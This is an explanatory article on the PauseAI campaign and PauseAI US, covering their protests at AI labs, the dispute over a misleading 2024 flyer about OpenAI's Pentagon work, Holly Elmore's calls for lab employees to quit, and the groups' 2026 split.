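# PauseAI's protests and appeals aimed at AI lab employees

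## PauseAI's origins, its first office protests and its advice to AI workers, 2023

PauseAI is a volunteer campaign that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence until developers can show that it is safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. Its supporters fear that AI companies will build systems that nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. They lobby politicians, publish articles and hold protests, some outside the offices of AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models.

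Meindertsma was 31 and ran a software firm called Ontola. He began to worry about AI after hearing a talk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023), a Politico article. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and other companies rushed to respond, he opened a group on the chat service Discord and put his job on hold to campaign full time. He said the rate of progress scared him most, because he saw nothing like it in alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) for *Safety First*, a Wired profile. By late May the Discord group had about 140 members. Meindertsma said most of them worked in tech or had a background in AI safety, so the early protesters had much in common with the people whose offices they stood outside.

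The group has since become an international organisation. PauseAI's *About Us* page names Maxime Fournes as chief executive and Meindertsma as chair of the board, and lists chapters in about a dozen countries, including Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

Its central demand is narrower than a ban on AI. In the proposal that PauseAI (2024) put forward, nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

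- it had more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers could expect it to outdo GPT-4.

A treaty signed by all members of the United Nations would set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would have to approve new models before release and training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gave the example of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the first threshold. The rules would not cover narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans.

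By February 2025, when several labs had moved well past GPT-4, PauseAI (2025) had reworded its opening demand to cover "the most powerful general AI systems" and called the pause temporary. The 2024 text allowed that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, and said that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. The proposed pause therefore has no end date and would end only if a condition were met.

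On paper, PauseAI's plan does not depend on lab employees. It expects governments to impose a halt, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. But employees are an obvious audience for such a campaign. Few people know how to train a leading model, so a lab cannot easily replace them. They know what is happening inside before outsiders do, and an engineer who warns about the product they are building is hard to dismiss as ignorant. PauseAI's 2024 proposal also gave them a role in enforcing a treaty, with rewards for whistleblowers as one way to catch forbidden training runs.

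### The pickets of May 2023

The first protests took place within four days of each other, in three cities. In London, the organiser, Alistair Stewart, planned to protest outside the King's Cross building of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, at midday on Friday 19 May and again on the evening of Monday 22 May. Over the weekend between, he planned to recruit outside a London conference of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has sent many people into AI safety jobs. The plan that PauseAI (2023) published called for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and openly proposed putting "social pressure" on DeepMind and other companies. The approach was to be gentle, though, with flyers or badges for DeepMind employees and passers-by, "respectful, cooperative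 conversations", and perhaps some costumes.

Stewart hoped for up to 30 people, but nobody seems to have published an attendance count. He launched the protest with Joseph Miller, who went on to lead PauseAI's British chapter. They set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. It is unknown whether any DeepMind employees stopped to talk. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) mentioned the protest within the week.

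In San Francisco, campaigners announced a three-day picket at OpenAI's headquarters, starting on the afternoon of Saturday 20 May. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) billed it as the first protest in history about AI safety, although Stewart's first London protest date had already passed. The campaigners called for an international summit on AI safety and asked OpenAI to support a pause on giant AI experiments. That phrase came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The organisers expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff, and wrote that the company was in the perfect position to take responsibility. No turnout figure or account of a conversation with an employee survives, and starting on a Saturday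 probably made it harder to reach staff.

The Brussels protest, on Tuesday 23 May, is the best documented of the three. Five people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office while the company held an AI event inside. One carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." The protesters chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but they addressed their demands to governments, and to the European Union in particular. They wanted a summit on the dangers of AI and a pause in development until society is ready. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not voluntarily give up their competitive position. It also quoted Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI lab Anthropic, who said he had never met anyone in a lab who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" with the next generation of models below 1%. Microsoft's press office answered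 with a general statement about a "collective obligation" to act responsibly, and there is no sign that the protesters reached anyone else in the building.

PauseAI now describes its Brussels protest as its first public action, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) repeats this. But the group's list of protests puts London and San Francisco before it, and Volpicelli, writing the day after Brussels, mentioned both. The list marks two of its fourteen entries for 2023 as "not officially PauseAI": a protest at University College London on 24 May and one in San Francisco on 29 September. The three office pickets are not marked this way.

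There is little record of the pickets reaching lab employees. Turnout is known only for Brussels, where five people protested outside a lobbying office rather than a lab. The pickets worked better as publicity, since the Brussels protest got an article in Politico. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that the subject is new enough for even small protests to get good coverage. Over the following weeks the group moved to more political settings, protesting at the UN building in New York on 3 June and in London's Parliament Square on 8 June.

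### What PauseAI asks of people who work in AI

The group also addressed AI workers in writing. On its website, PauseAI's *Take action* has a short set of requests for them, which in the version of July 2025 ran to four:

- Do not work towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Anyone with an idea for making AI systems ten times faster should not build it, spread it or talk about it.
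- Talk to managers and colleagues about the risks, and try to get them to take an institutional position.
- Hold a seminar on AI safety at work.
- Sign the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from May 2023 which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

None of the requests in PauseAI's list is to quit. Three of them make most sense for someone who stays, since a person who has resigned has no manager to persuade and no workplace to hold a seminar in. Someone whose whole job is capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more powerful, could hardly comply with the first request without changing teams or leaving. PauseAI does not say this, and its example is about holding back a clever idea. Signing the statement is a small step for an employee, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it themselves.

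An older copy of PauseAI's *Take action* has the same wording for the requests about superintelligence, management and seminars, so PauseAI did not make them milder later. Such mild requests don't fit well with the group's own explanation of why there is no Pause yet. PauseAI writes in its theory of change that people inside the labs "tend to understand the risks" but have strong incentives to work on capabilities instead of safety. If that is right, a seminar would mostly tell them what they already know. To counter the incentives, PauseAI proposes action from outside the labs, through either a treaty or a halt forced through the handful of companies that design and make AI chips.

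Meindertsma seems to have said little about lab employees. He told Volpicelli he wanted to get people into an "act" mode and have them contact their politicians. He does not appear to have urged lab staff to quit in any interview, article or post. The website's requests are unsigned, so they are better read as the organisation's position than as his words.

### Elmore's case for going to the public

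Holly Elmore, in the United States, took a sharper view of lab employees. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had spent about ten years in effective altruism, first as an organiser at Harvard and later at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had heard about AI risk during those years but had not worked on it. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she explained why people like her had avoided public campaigning. She said the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and campaigners worried about catastrophic risk, had assumed that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy.

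The open letter of March 2023 changed Elmore's mind. The following week, the pollster YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults favoured a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% in favour. Elmore concluded that the old excuse no longer held and expected her colleagues to agree, but few did. She took up the work herself and, as she later wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, lost her job because of it. In the same post she dates her break with the movement to 2023, when the funder Open Philanthropy gave her what she considered nonsensical reasons for not exploring a Pause.

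Elmore's 2023 argument borrowed a distinction from animal welfare campaigning between an "inside game" of negotiating with companies and officials and an "outside game" of applying pressure through protest and publicity. She thought the two helped each other, because a meat producer has more reason to deal with moderate reformers when it also faces more confrontational ones. Nearly everyone in the AI safety community played the inside game, and many were employed by the labs or dependent on their goodwill. She argued that a public campaign could fill the gap with little money and no rare technical skill. It would also shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show their products were safe before building them.

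She also thought that trying to influence the labs from within was doing damage. Most people do not expect someone to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect others from it, so when they see safety researchers on a lab's payroll, they may decide that the danger is exaggerated or the warnings insincere. She compared this to climate activists and oil executives going to the same parties and dating each other. The labs, she said, had "captured the people who cared about it". As evidence, she cited the growing tendency to treat safety as building a model and then testing it, which she considered just another form of development. Her interviewer objected that safety research had only begun to make headway once there were capable models to study. Elmore asked whether it had made the progress it needed to, and he admitted that it had not. His objection still stands, though, because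 slow progress with powerful models does not show that researchers would do better without them.

People in the AI safety community told Holly Elmore that confrontation would sour their relations with the labs. She granted that this was possible, but thought AI safety was now too widely discussed for one group's behaviour to damage everyone else's reputation. She worried more about politics. If Donald Trump took up the phrase "Pause AI", she wrote, it could become a partisan slogan overnight, and she saw no real protection against that. She also took seriously the problem of overhang: if a Pause limits computing power while algorithms keep improving, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden and dangerous jump. She replied in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, that a long Pause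 would slow those improvements too, as demand for chips fell and engineers took other jobs.

The polls support Elmore's case less strongly than she claimed. They were mostly about a six-month pause, while she wanted a global one with no end date, and a favourable answer to a pollster is weak evidence that someone will turn up to a protest, write to a politician or change their vote. She also cited historical examples, including women's suffrage and the temperance movement, but acknowledged that it is hard to prove what a protest caused.

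Holly Elmore held a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. PauseAI lists it as unofficial, and jacobjacob introduced her at the time as an independent organiser in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. About 25 people came to object to Meta releasing its language models for anyone to download. Journalists showed more interest than she could comfortably handle. In October she held a second protest in a San Francisco park, one of seven around the world timed for the British government's AI safety summit. It drew less attention than she had expected. She thought this was because a company makes a better story than a summit, since onlookers can see at once who is complaining about whom.

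By early 2024 Elmore was incorporating PauseAI US to do this work in America. It shared a name and a cause with Meindertsma's group but had its own leadership from the start. In 2026, the year the two groups fell out publicly, PauseAI described the American group as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Elmore planned her next protest at OpenAI for about 4:30 pm on 12 February 2024, so that the protesters could speak to employees as they left work.

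## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI and the dispute over its message

Elmore started planning the OpenAI protest about six weeks ahead, as a general demonstration against the company. She refocused it after news broke that OpenAI had dropped a ban on military uses of its models and was working with the Pentagon. Her protests combine a specific "small ask", tied to the news so that journalists have a reason to come, with a "big ask", which is always a Pause. She assumed that most onlookers would take in only the big ask. The small ask for 12 February was that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon.

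### What OpenAI had changed

The ban was part of OpenAI's usage policy for its public services. Until 10 January 2024 the policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. That day OpenAI rewrote the policy without announcing it and removed the words "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited using its services to harm oneself or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later. Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix added that nobody, including the military, could use its technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

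The Pentagon work was modest. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described it on 16 January in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). OpenAI was developing open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as part of a contest to find software that automatically repairs security flaws. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the contest. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the US government about preventing veteran suicide.

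Some experts already expected the company to go further. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that a ban on "weapons" alone still allowed OpenAI to support military operations, as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined.

### The evening of 12 February

Dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on a Monday evening as employees were leaving. PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that it was the main organiser. Its partner was No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the more confrontational Stop AI later in 2024.

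VentureBeat reported that both groups pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to quit their work on advanced AI systems. PauseAI had never asked this of AI workers in its written advice. It is unclear whether the protesters wanted engineers to leave the company or only move to other work. VentureBeat quoted the two organisers but no employees, so, as with the 2023 pickets, there is little evidence of how staff responded.

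Elmore said she "would be so happy" if OpenAI cut its ties with the military. She saw the policy change as part of a pattern. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when the board did so that November, he was reinstated. She asked what the company's policies were for if they did not restrict it.

### Samin's complaint

Mikhail Samin, who was working on a website in favour of an AI moratorium, went to the protest with his own sign. The next day he published a complaint, *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The post at first left out Elmore's name and treated the matter as a failure of the whole community. Samin added her name after she replied.

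His complaint began with what he accepted was an honest mistake. In her first announcement, Elmore had written that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that states the company's mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected this before the protest and added a note admitting the error.

Samin objected to the corrected version, arguing that readers would conclude that OpenAI had changed its rules so that it could work on military applications of AI. In that version, Elmore wrote that OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" and that, according to TIME, the company "would be taking the Pentagon as a client". She added that OpenAI could not be trusted if its "ethical and safety boundaries can be revised out of convenience". She did not mention cybersecurity, veterans or the ban on weapons, which was still in force.

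He also thought the usage policy was irrelevant. It covered the services anyone could sign up for, and OpenAI had always been free to make a separate agreement with the Pentagon, even one to develop weapons. In his view, the company had therefore not moved any ethical boundary of its own.

His evidence that people had been misled came mostly from conversations. The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the Pentagon work was and agreed that the message was misleading. All three would have been happy to attend a more general protest against OpenAI. He also wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to oppose military work that they thought might be helping Israel. He suggested, as a test for organisers, that learning more about the facts should make people more likely to attend.

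Samin had told Elmore on 31 January that people without the background could misread the line about the Pentagon. He now wanted the EA community to design mechanisms to stop individuals from putting out messages like this one.

### Elmore's reply and her concession

Elmore answered the charge about the charter by explaining that she had quoted the real charter in an early draft of the press release, then started using "charter" for both documents, and her proofreaders missed it. When she noticed, she spent hours tracking down every copy. She also told the protesters' group chat, but she could not reach people who had only seen a flyer. She argued that the protest was still worth holding because she had planned it before the military story appeared. In response to Samin's mechanisms, she said that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need EA's approval for what it did.

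She was within her rights on the last point, but the rest of her answer addressed the one mistake that Samin had already excused. The discussion made more progress when a commenter called Jason set aside the question of motive and went through the flyer in twelve numbered points. He imagined someone who knew almost nothing about AI safety, received the flyer and later found out that the Pentagon work was only on open-source cybersecurity, and perhaps suicide prevention. He thought this person would feel significantly misled, would probably stop listening to the organisation, and might even think slightly better of OpenAI than if they had never seen the flyer.

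Jason gave two reasons. The first was that Elmore had not said what the work was, and an ordinary reader would assume it was something more traditionally military. The second was that she had begun the sentence about the Pentagon with "Then", right after a sentence about warfare and harm, which invited readers to connect the two. Confusing the charter with the usage policy made no difference to either problem. Jason also warned that people who decide both sides are spinning the facts usually do nothing, which benefits the more powerful side. Jason did not say whether Elmore had been "deceptive", because the word implies a judgement about her state of mind.

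Elmore accepted much of this. She wrote under Samin's post that she perhaps had the "curse of knowledge", having thought about the issue so much that she did not realize people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She said she would also have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy if she had thought it through instead of rushing to replace one wrong word. But she stood by the small ask, arguing that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" and that people who did not want AI weapons had reason to object early.

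### Which charges hold

The corrected announcement was misleading, as Elmore came close to saying herself. VentureBeat repeated that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client and, like the announcement, did not explain what the work was, although The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* did mention cybersecurity. The word "client" was also doubtful, because in April 2024 OpenAI told a reporter for The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) that it had not sold any tools to the Department of Defense. It is unclear how many protesters the wording misled, since Samin spoke to three people out of dozens and is the only source for what they told him.

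There is no good evidence that Elmore meant to deceive anyone. She publicly corrected the error she recognised, which someone trying to smear OpenAI would be unlikely to do. But she was careless, because Samin had warned her twelve days before the protest. She later said she had found his criticisms confusing and had told him weeks earlier that she needed no more of his input. He denied that she had told him this, and offered to share their messages.

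Samin's point about separate contracts is only half right. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the clearest case for it in the same thread. He wrote that terms of service are mainly commitments by users to a company, so a company that changes them or grants an exception has not gone back on its word. The old policy fits that description. Under the terms quoted in The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), OpenAI could ask customers to change what they were doing, or could suspend their accounts. The policy could also be bypassed through Microsoft, which resold OpenAI's models and told The Intercept that Microsoft's policies would apply if the Pentagon used the models through a Microsoft contract.

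Yet OpenAI had treated the ban as an obstacle. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it was not clear whether the old rule on "military" uses would have allowed projects like the one with DARPA, and that the company changed the policy partly to clarify this. Makanju told Bloomberg that the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". So Elmore was right that the policy change and the Pentagon work were connected, but wrong to present the change as a broken promise.

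Habryka had another objection, which would have applied even if the flyer had been accurate. He had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, partly because he did not see how military contracts added much to the risk of human extinction. He worried that if he turned up to support a Pause, organisers would count him as a supporter of some unrelated cause. This is a drawback of choosing a small ask for its news value, because everyone who came for the big ask appears to endorse the small one too.

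JWS, another commenter, called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup" and predicted that the quarrel over the flyer would do more harm than the flyer itself. JWS also thought Samin's mechanisms were unnecessary, because a community enforces its norms by arguing about them in public, as this one was doing.

### OpenAI's military work since the protest

OpenAI kept working with the Pentagon. In June 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes that the Pentagon said were for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" (Reuters, *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*, 2025). OpenAI described the work in milder terms, giving health care for service members and cyber defence as examples. It also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, which counts against Samin's claim that the policies do not affect separate contracts.

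A much bigger step followed on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. Hours earlier, the government had designated its rival Anthropic a supply chain risk after Anthropic insisted on explicit contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that OpenAI had accepted use for "any lawful purpose", but that OpenAI said the agreement contained the same two limits.

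The company published part of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The weapons clause is narrower than that list suggests. It bars the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI responds that its models will run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. On 2 March it added stronger wording against surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the change in a comment quoted by Fortune, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

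Under contract documents released after a lawsuit, OpenAI's engineers can now be sent to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run American military operations, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In another of the documents, the Pentagon asked for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

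Elmore's fear that the 2024 projects would lead to more military work has held up much better than her flyer. Within about two years OpenAI went from a cybersecurity contest to classified military networks. Samin had called the 2024 projects beneficial, and perhaps they were, but he gave little weight to where they might lead. The flyer was still inaccurate, because it described OpenAI's work in February 2024, which was not on weapons. Granting Elmore's small ask probably would not have prevented the later contracts either. OpenAI could have restored the ban in its usage policy and still negotiated an exception for the Pentagon, much as Samin and Habryka said. Elmore could have made her argument without misleading anyone by saying that OpenAI had dropped its ban, started with cybersecurity and given no assurance about what it would do next.

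## Elmore's call for employees to quit, and PauseAI's break with PauseAI US, 2025–2026

PauseAI's website advised AI workers to talk to their managers and hold seminars. Elmore (2025) asked for much more in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, an EA Forum post of 9 April. She told people who had joined a leading lab in the hope of making it safer that they were "deluded" and should wake up and quit.

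### The argument of April 2025

Elmore accepted that these jobs had once made sense. The labs had resources for safety research that universities lacked, and a few careful people might have shaped the labs' culture while they were small. In 2016 she had thought it was a good idea to place safety-minded people at OpenAI. She thought the jobs stopped making sense when ChatGPT was released, because the companies then had a method that worked, a very valuable product and rivals to beat.

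She argued that one new employee cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has duties to its investors and is racing its competitors. She cited OpenAI, whose safety teams proved expendable in the two years after ChatGPT's release. She thought Anthropic was going the same way, since its safety research did not stop it from building ever bigger models.

She also argued that the company changes newcomers too slowly for them to notice. She gave little evidence for this and admitted that she had left out much of her reasoning. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long involved in effective altruism, replied that it did not match his impression of people at the labs, and asked what signs of corruption she would expect to see. Jason, a commenter who took no side on whether people should quit, made a better case for her claim than she had. He suggested that people underestimate how much money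 and prestige affect their judgement. Almost everyone also believes that they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. This does not show who is wrong in any particular case, but a new hire among a thousand colleagues is more likely to be wrong than most people.

As a precaution, Jason suggested that anyone who took a lab job anyway live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave. Such announcements would also let outsiders test Elmore's prediction by checking whether employees stay after the company does what they said would make them leave.

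Elmore called silence "the real harm". Some lab employees have signed non-disclosure agreements, and other people hold back because they hope to be hired, want to cooperate with lab researchers or trust friends who work there. This is the strongest part of her argument, because it does not require anyone to be corrupt and it applies to people who will never work at a lab. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the effect could exist, but thought it was worse among people who want jobs in AI policy. He added that it was a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance from the labs.

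### What employees might achieve by staying

The commenter calebp listed reasons to work at a lab. Employees can do safety research with plenty of resources, learn from the best people in the field and influence their colleagues. They can warn governments if something goes wrong. They may also be able to steer the company when it is about to build or release something truly dangerous. calebp said people should consider these benefits, but did not claim that they outweighed the costs.

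The last two benefits depend on the employee still being there, and still willing to act, after years of the pressures that Elmore described. Research can help sooner. Cotton-Barratt pointed to a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, which he thought would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore considered such papers toothless. She would rather persuade the public that it is wrong to keep training bigger models before anyone knows they will be safe.

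They disagreed mostly about whether a Pause is possible. Elmore said that countries had already agreed on nonproliferation treaties, and that coordination was tractable while alignment was not. Cotton-Barratt answered that AI is worth far more to the economy than the weapons those treaties covered, so a Pause would be harder to agree and to enforce. He thought a Pause would probably require a large shift first, such as a near-consensus among scientists, public alarm about AI's effects on everyday life, or better tools for reasoning and cooperation. A researcher who resigns to campaign may do far more good than one who writes another paper if Elmore is right, but gives up useful work for a campaign that is unlikely to succeed soon if Cotton-Barratt is right.

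### What happens to the jobs they leave

Jason asked Elmore what would happen if all the effective altruists at the labs left at once, and whether less cautious replacements would make things worse. She expected that "almost nothing would change at the labs". She thought the companies would follow their own agenda whoever held the jobs, while the AI safety movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Another commenter, OscarD, wondered why the labs paid such high salaries to people who made no difference. Will Aldred suggested that these employees might be failing to make the company safer while still helping it build profitable AI.

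If a safety researcher resigns and the lab hires the next-best candidate, the effect on the lab is the difference between the two people. Elmore assumes this difference hardly matters, because executives set the lab's direction. Her critics assume it sometimes does, for instance when a worried employee would raise an alarm and a less worried replacement would not. If the person who leaves does capabilities work, the lab mainly loses skill and may slow down a little until it fills the post.

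A mass resignation would be different. The lab might not find enough qualified replacements, and the departures would make news. Elmore gave Jason the same answer for this case, although her reason, that a single hire has no influence over a large company, applies only to individuals. But she later told Shapira in a mid-2026 interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she suspected Anthropic made some of its decisions to appease its employees, which would mean that staff have some power when enough of them are unhappy.

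If nothing changes at the lab, most of the benefit of quitting must come from what the person does next. An engineer who leaves to campaign for a Pause does what Elmore wants. One who signs a non-disclosure agreement and moves quietly to another software company is no longer, in her phrase, "a henchman for a supervillain megaproject", but adds little to the campaign.

In the comments on *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a reader estimated that charities could lose $100,000 a year in donations if a single employee quit. Elmore replied that people could earn similar salaries elsewhere. The reader pointed out that her post had said the money would be hard to give up. Elmore said she had not expected many lab employees to be donating it.

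### From appeal to condemnation

By May 2025 Elmore had posted a farewell to the EA Forum, titled "'Influence from within' on AI doesn't work, so bye bye". She admitted that it was hypocritical to keep trying to change effective altruism while telling lab employees that they could not change their companies. She wrote that she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked at a lab, but that they could always contact her if they wanted to "spill dirt" or needed help leaving.

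One reader, who had given $30,000 to PauseAI partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, told her it was a mistake to write off people like them. Another cited a survey of the forum's users in which only 5% wanted to speed up AI, while 39% wanted to pause it immediately or never build AGI. A third pointed out that the survey didn't address her complaint. She was angry with people who thought the labs might kill everyone but stayed on good terms with them, and people who favour a pause can do that too.

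In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post explaining his decision, he wrote that AI had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore responded "Sellout" on X and called the post "grade A cope". The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until then, but began to wonder whether that was too forgiving. Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had set out every reason not to take the job and then taken it, as if listing the objections had dealt with them.

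Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates and is a member of PauseAI US, suggested that recruits like Carlsmith could instead set conditions, such as the right to say publicly that they work at Anthropic and that somebody should stop it. He suggested that if enough candidates demanded such terms together, they would have some of the leverage of a union. Elmore wished that people would do this, but doubted that the company would honor the terms. She said that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told her that conditional safety commitments were the way forward. She said Anthropic had since dropped two sets of these commitments and Hubinger still worked there.

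Around the end of 2025, Elmore returned to the forum to ask for donations and, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, called working at a lab "evil". A commenter, Tristan, asked whether her donors had come from her angry posts or from her earlier ones arguing for a Pause. She accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew him then explained that he had worked with a member of her team on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying, and asked her to consider that she was "shooting at the wrong targets". Another reader thought the tone did attract effective altruists who were tired of the movement's caution, but nobody offered figures.

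Elmore said she was harsh because politeness does not work on lab employees. She told Shapira that Anthropic employees have a practised answer ready if she asks whether they have considered the dangers, but that an insult might at least make them look at their own motives. She rejected the idea that she owed them the benefit of the doubt, because "the benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on".

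Shapira accepted about half of this. He thought it was fair to tell someone that taking a lab job is wrong, but not to claim to know their motives. When the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI, Elmore had said that Ball really wanted to be at Anthropic, and Shapira pointed out that she did not know this. She replied that she was willing to speculate more than debaters are supposed to. Such speculation weakens her case, because an employee who can show that she is wrong about their motives can easily avoid the question of whether they should be doing the job.

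As Elmore's language about lab staff grew harsher, PauseAI US focused less on them. It had turned from protests at company offices to putting voters in touch with their representatives, and she had moved from San Francisco to Washington.

### Holly's basilisk

In 2026 Elmore added a threat to the moral appeal. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagined a "warning shot", an AI disaster large enough to bring about a Pause but small enough for humanity to survive. She predicted that the public would then want to punish those responsible, and told lab employees that "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail". The title adapts Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help to build it.

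She compared the trials to those at Nuremberg, where the Allies prosecuted Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity, a charge without precedent. Officers pleaded that they were following orders. Elmore expected AI companies to plead what she called the "Anthropic Defense", that somebody worse would have built the technology if they had not. This is the replacement argument again, used to excuse a company. Elmore had used a version of it in 2025, when she said that the labs would carry on much the same without their safety staff.

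She also listed a February 2026 strike on an Iranian school, which killed about 120 children, among the charges Anthropic would face. The evidence does not establish what part, if any, Anthropic's model Claude played. Elmore told Shapira that people might never know exactly what happened, but she still held the company responsible.

In the interview she said that jail would be a just punishment for people who knowingly put others at such risk. She did not advocate executions or vigilante justice, and thought that prosecutors might waive jail for those who helped make the world safe. She wanted employees to think about an outcome they were ignoring, so that they would leave. Shapira was not persuaded. He preferred to outlaw building superintelligence and punish only those who broke the law afterwards.

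The threat of jail gives employees a reason to quit only if quitting earns them leniency, and Elmore's post offered none. Someone who has already spent five years at a lab might conclude that a Pause would be personally dangerous and work harder to prevent one. The leniency she mentioned to Shapira would reduce this problem, but it was much less prominent than the prediction of jail.

### PauseAI disendorses the leadership of PauseAI US

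Earlier in 2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes had asked readers not to confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. A commenter on their post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, replied that the public would see whatever one group did as reflecting on the other. By early September, PauseAI had announced in a statement Fournes emailed to supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership".

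The statement's rule for talking about people at the labs was to criticise what they do but never attack their character. PauseAI presented this as part of its commitment to nonviolence. It also said it wanted to make changing sides easy, because it believed the AI safety community was beginning to come round to a Pause. The rule had some basis in PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, in which protesters promise to avoid "physical or verbal aggression" and derogatory remarks. After attacks on Sam Altman and his home that spring, the group had also published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*.

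Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to start the AI safety community, thought PauseAI had good reasons to cut ties with PauseAI US. He did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasoning, and others attacked it. Yudkowsky had already fallen out with Elmore over her attacks on lab employees. By her account, he compared her attacks to executing prisoners of war and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement.

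Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as violence. He argued that people need to be able to judge one another's character to cooperate ethically, and that failing to see this was one of the key mistakes that had left the AI safety movement "ideologically captured". Oliver Habryka also thought the logic made no sense. He suspected that PauseAI was afraid of upsetting large funders, some of whom had been angry about PauseAI US. He also asked why a movement against the labs wanted to bring them into talks at all.

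Ngo is right to object to the rule as PauseAI worded it. If Altman has broken promises, voters and officials have good reason to ask whether he will break the next one, which is a question about his character. PauseAI could have defended a narrower rule. One participant in the discussion suggested that organisations should state what a company did and leave judgments of character to individuals, because members tend to repeat an organisation's words as a party line. This rule would still have put PauseAI at odds with Elmore, who regards her personal attacks as representing PauseAI US.

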